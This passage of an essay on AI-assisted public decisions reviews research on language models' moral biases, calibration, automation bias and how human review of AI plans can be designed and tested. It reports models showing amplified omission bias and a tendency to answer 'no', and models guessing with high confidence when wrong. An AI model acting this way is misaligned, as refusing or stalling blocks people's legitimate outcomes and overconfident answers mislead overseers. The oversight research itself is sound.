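One possible reason for a discount is that defendants have brought the suspicion on themselves. Stevenson and Mayson accept that this intuition is strong, but it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Mayson tests it by imagining a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits the driving licence office and briefly locks up anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, yet one Florida tool puts defendants with the same risk in its high-risk group. If danger to others is the only reason for jailing someone, it is hard to see why a pending charge should make such a difference.

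The harm and benefit are closer for milder measures than for jail. Suppose a month of electronic monitoring is as bad as one day in jail and prevents half of all violent offences. For the highest-risk COMPAS group, monitoring would do as much harm per person as about 0.033 assaults and prevent 0.0125, so it would fail the test. If police made arrests for only one in four offences, monitoring would prevent 0.05 and pass. A court deciding whether to monitor someone would therefore need to know how much crime doesn't lead to arrest, even though that makes little difference to whether it should jail them.

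## Whether AI models and human reviewers catch the errors

US courts that use risk scores generally leave the decision to a judge, who can ignore the score. The region could likewise have a person decide whether its screening plan meets the threshold, or it could let the AI decide alone. But in experiments, language models change their answers to moral dilemmas when the wording changes, and people who check an AI's work often accept its mistakes.

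### Models that prefer to do nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old. The models were more altruistic than the people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the models had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for inaction even when acting might help more people.

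Omission bias differs from a harm weight, although both would protect the budget patient. A harm weight makes an AI reluctant to stop the drug because that harms someone, while omission bias makes it reluctant to act even on a plan that harms nobody. The models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, which fits omission bias better than a harm weight.

Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

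A developer who tests only one wording can easily confuse the two biases. The invented figures below show how an AI with both might answer the region's question.

| Question | Answers "no" | In effect, stops the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Should the region stop paying for the drug? | 90% | 10% |
| Should the region keep paying for the drug? | 60% | 60% |

This AI stops the drug 35% of the time on average, which would be an omission bias of 15 percentage points if the two options were otherwise evenly matched. Its tendency to answer no then moves the figure by 25 points, down to 10% on the first question and up to 60% on the second. A developer who asked only the first question would think the AI very protective of patients, while the second alone would make it seem slightly too ready to sacrifice them.

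Cheung and colleagues found both biases in two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people for comparison. One experiment used everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. So the biases probably come from what developers and users reward in a chatbot, rather than from a considered view about harm.

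### Other changes of wording

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can usually save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. They presented each version under ten moral framings, such as altruism, fairness and legality, for a total of 3,780 decisions. The models chose to intervene more often under some framings than others. Some variation is reasonable, since a model told to put the law first should sometimes answer differently from one told to be altruistic. But the variation also means that whoever writes the AI's instructions may be choosing its answer.

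Some changes in AI models' answers are unjustified because only the wording or labels of the dilemma changed. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* uses dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a press summary of research on similar dilemmas, reports that labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change which people a chatbot chose to save. In *Do No Harm*, two Llama models gave very different answers to the same choice when the question changed from harming one person to save many to letting many die to avoid harming one.

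Researchers also usually make the model choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to answer, the researchers sent a standard follow-up telling it to pick an option. Forcing a choice makes sense for comparing models with people. But an AI that controls a budget might do best to decline and pass the case to an official, and a forced choice hides how often it would do that.

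A bigger limitation for the region is that trolley problems normally state the outcome as a fact, so the model doesn't have to decide how sure it is that five people will die. A more useful test would describe a programme that causes one patient's death and saves either three lives or none, and vary the chance that it works. The model's harm weight would be three times the chance at which it switches from refusing to accepting. If it switched at 50% under one wording and at 80% under another, its weights would be 1.5 and 2.4. With a corrected gain of two lives, the model would then take away the patient's drug under the first wording but not under the second.

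### Models in groups

To get a cheap second opinion, an organization might have several copies of an AI discuss each case. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how such discussion affects the moral judgements of six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated from one to seven how acceptable an action was, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies of itself.

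In dilemmas where somebody must directly harm one person to help others, such as by pushing him to his death, models gave higher ratings in groups than alone. The odds of a rating above any given level rose by a factor of about 1.8. For example, a model with a 30% chance of rating such an act five or higher when working alone would have about a 44% chance in a group. The factor ranged from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was clear only in groups of three, to more than five for Gemma 3.

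Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several, apparently because discussion makes them pay more attention to consequences. The reasons for the models' shift were less consistent. GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a moral rule when doing so gave the best result. Llama 3.3's responses became more favourable even to some choices with the worst overall results, which is hard to defend on any moral theory.

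The ratings didn't change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. Stopping a payment from an office is more like flipping a switch than pushing someone, so a group of AIs might treat the budget patient the same way a single AI would. Still, a second copy of a model is a poor substitute for a second reviewer, because the case for two reviewers assumed that their mistakes were independent. Copies start with the same weaknesses and then influence each other.

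### How often models guess

An AI that applies a threshold needs to know how likely it is to be right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Language models have often been poorly calibrated on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked leading models to answer expert-level exam questions and state their confidence in each answer. In the first results, the models got fewer than one in ten right but usually reported high confidence. Current models get far more of these questions right.

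More recent figures measure a simpler skill, declining to answer a question instead of getting it wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In the October version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for factual accuracy.

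Knowing more facts and knowing one's limits are therefore different abilities. The benchmark also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score and the other published figures are enough to estimate how two of the models divide their answers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
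| Partial answer or none | 37% | 10% |
| Share of full answers that are right | 93% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but someone who receives a full answer from Gemini 4 Carbon has more reason to believe it.

The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts a point for a wrong one, so a model does best by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. By Kaplan's formula, somebody who thinks a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal should want the model to answer only when it is at least 95% sure. A model could therefore follow the best strategy for the benchmark and still guess far too often for the region.

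### What a factual quiz can't show

A model may be able to tell that it doesn't know the answer to a quiz question, because the question specifies the fact it needs. With the estimate of three lives, it has no such clue, because nothing in the region's records shows that a surgeon is missing from them. The earlier test of GPT-5.3 on causal questions showed that a model can produce a plausible figure without adjusting for anything.

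Good calibration across many ordinary questions can also hide bad calibration on the few that matter. An AI that makes 1,000 forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right looks perfectly calibrated. But 100 of those forecasts could be based on confounded records and concern plans that sacrifice a patient, and only 40 of them might be right. The AI would then have gotten 860 of the other 900 right, or almost 96%.

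Nobody can check such forecasts by waiting, either, because the region sees only what happens under the plan it chooses. The region could instead ask the AI to predict the results of unpublished randomized trials. That would test the AI's causal forecasts against a good estimate of the truth, though it might do worse on questions where trials are harder to run.

### Judges who see a risk score

The same difficulty arises in judging human decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) avoided part of it in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, a randomized study in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each of 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment, one of the risk tools courts use before trial. Seeing it made little overall difference to judges' decisions or defendants'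 later behavior. There were hints that judges became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests whether the scores made judges more accurate in choosing whom to release without cash bail. Random assignment makes this test possible. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants.

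| | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of those, arrested again | 140 | 144 |
| Of those, not arrested again | 560 | 576 |

Because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judges released 16 more of these people in one group, they must have imposed bail unnecessarily on about 16 fewer. So in this example the score prevents about 16 unnecessary bail orders but leads to four more arrests, although nobody observed what the people who had to pay bail would have done if released without it.

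In the real data, the scores did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. The tool alone would generally have done worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its score. This gives some support for human review, since the judges avoided errors that the tool would have made, but much weaker support for expecting a score to improve a competent official's decisions. The study covers only one county and one fairly simple tool.

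### When people and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining the two led to losses on tasks that involved choosing between options, but showed more promise for creating content.

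The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can presumably tell more easily when the AI is wrong.

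These results are a reason not to add a reviewer by default, but they measure average performance, and the region should care more about some errors than others. Suppose an AI approves 100 plans, of which 90 each save one life on balance and ten each lose 15. The AI is right 90% of the time, but its decisions lose 60 lives overall. A cautious reviewer then rejects eight of the bad plans and 20 of the good ones. Now only 78% of the final decisions are right, but they save 40 lives overall, so it would be a mistake to judge the reviewer by accuracy alone.

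### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the first effect by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

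| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Reviewers with different levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to prefer an experienced reviewer. Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

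Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

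Both experiments included far more errors than a good system would make, which could have made people more suspicious than usual. In ordinary work, errors may be rare enough for a reviewer to stop looking for them, so a better AI can lead its reviewer to miss a larger share of the errors. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this effect in volunteers who looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

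Approval fatigue adds to this. The gate that Huang and Zhou describe keeps low-risk requests from reaching a reviewer, but she can still tire of reviewing the serious ones if nearly all of them turn out to be fine.

### Oversight as an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting a system's errors and overriding only those. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt systems they should not use at all, because someone is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the official who signed off on the decision takes the blame, rather than whoever chose or built the system.

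He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a decision, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review both before it goes ahead. For the region, this would mean testing whether officials can spot a confounded estimate before relying on them to do it, because a legal duty to have a person who can override the AI doesn't ensure that she will override the right decisions.

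Green's argument is strongest when people accept a doubtful system because humans oversee it. It has less force if the region would use the AI anyway, because even a weak reviewer might then prevent some deaths. If no reviewer can reliably catch the errors, the remedy might be not to let the AI handle such plans at all. That would protect the patient but could also leave the screened women without a programme that works.

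### Limiting the harm from a decision aid

Some decision aids require an expert to choose from a short list of options. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) observe that such a list can improve an expert's average accuracy but still cause errors she would have avoided alone. They give a method for keeping this form of counterfactual harm below a chosen limit.

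The system scores each possible answer and lists the best one, along with any others that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes the list longer. The method assumes that an expert who would pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. The system then does harm only when it leaves out the right answer and the expert would have picked that answer unaided. Anyone can count these cases from records of experts working unaided, so the risk can be measured without harming anyone.

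If k is the number of such cases among n records, the method chooses a cutoff for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of harm. With 1,000 records and a limit of 1%, k can be at most nine. The added ones allow for luck in the sample. They also mean that with fewer than 99 records, no cutoff can be shown to meet a 1% limit, even if k is zero.

The assumption concerns what the same expert would have done with a different list, so no experiment can confirm it. Researchers can test a weaker version, which requires only that experts do at least as well on average with the shorter list, but it gives a much less precise answer. Suppose experts alone are right in 770 of 1,000 cases, and the list omits the right answer in nine of those. In the 230 cases they get wrong, the list contains the right answer 200 times. The list could then help in up to 200 cases and confuse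 experts in just as many others without lowering the average. The true rate of harm could be anywhere from 0.9% to 20.9%.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on blurred or distorted photographs, which people sorted into 16 categories. One dataset had about 32,000 answers from 145 people working alone, and another about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people using lists. The method usually kept harm below the limit but was often stricter than necessary because it had few records to learn from. Every list that left anything out caused some harm. A limit of 1% ruled out the lists that gave the highest average accuracy.

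This is the same conflict as the one between harm weights and total benefit, except that the harm here is a mistake by the expert. How much accuracy to give up depends on the consequences of the mistakes, but the method treats all wrong answers as equally bad. It also needs records with known right answers, which the region doesn't have for its budget. Even without such records, the region can apply the lesson that any list of budget plans an AI gives an official should include keeping things as they are. Otherwise she can't refuse to sacrifice the patient, even if she clearly sees the mistake.

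### When sign-off improves decisions

A reviewer is most likely to help if she has information that the AI lacks, as the judges in Wisconsin may have had. It also matters whether she considers that information before or after she sees the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice, though they liked those designs least. The region could have its official talk to the hospital, then write down how many lives she expects screening to save and what else might explain the fall in deaths, before she opens the AI's report.

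That takes time, which an AI can help free up. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk so that usually one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and did 44% less reading. So automation bias doesn't always cancel out the benefit of an AI. But these radiologists were doing a familiar task and could soon find out from a biopsy whether a suspicion was right.

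The official must also be free to refuse. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written defence to her manager, she will approve plans she doubts. Requiring the same explanation for either decision would remove that pressure. A low refusal rate may mean that the AI's plans are good, so it doesn't prove there is a problem. Setting a target for refusals would only make her reject some plans at random.

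Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, because the official will never see what would have happened without screening. The region could instead plant flawed plans among the real ones and see whether she catches them. For example, analysts could take records from a programme that had no effect and alter the results as if a surgeon not mentioned in the records had improved them. They would leave a clue that she could find by calling the hospital. If she reviewed 200 real plans a year, two of them bad, adding 20 planted ones would raise the share of bad plans from 1% to 10%, which should also keep her more alert. No planted plan should be able to trigger or stop a real payment.

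Twenty tests are enough to reveal a serious weakness. If the reviewer caught ten, her true rate would probably be between 27% and 73%, so the region could rule out the 95% assumed in the earlier table. The region should also test the AI on the same planted plans to see how often it and the reviewer make the same mistakes.
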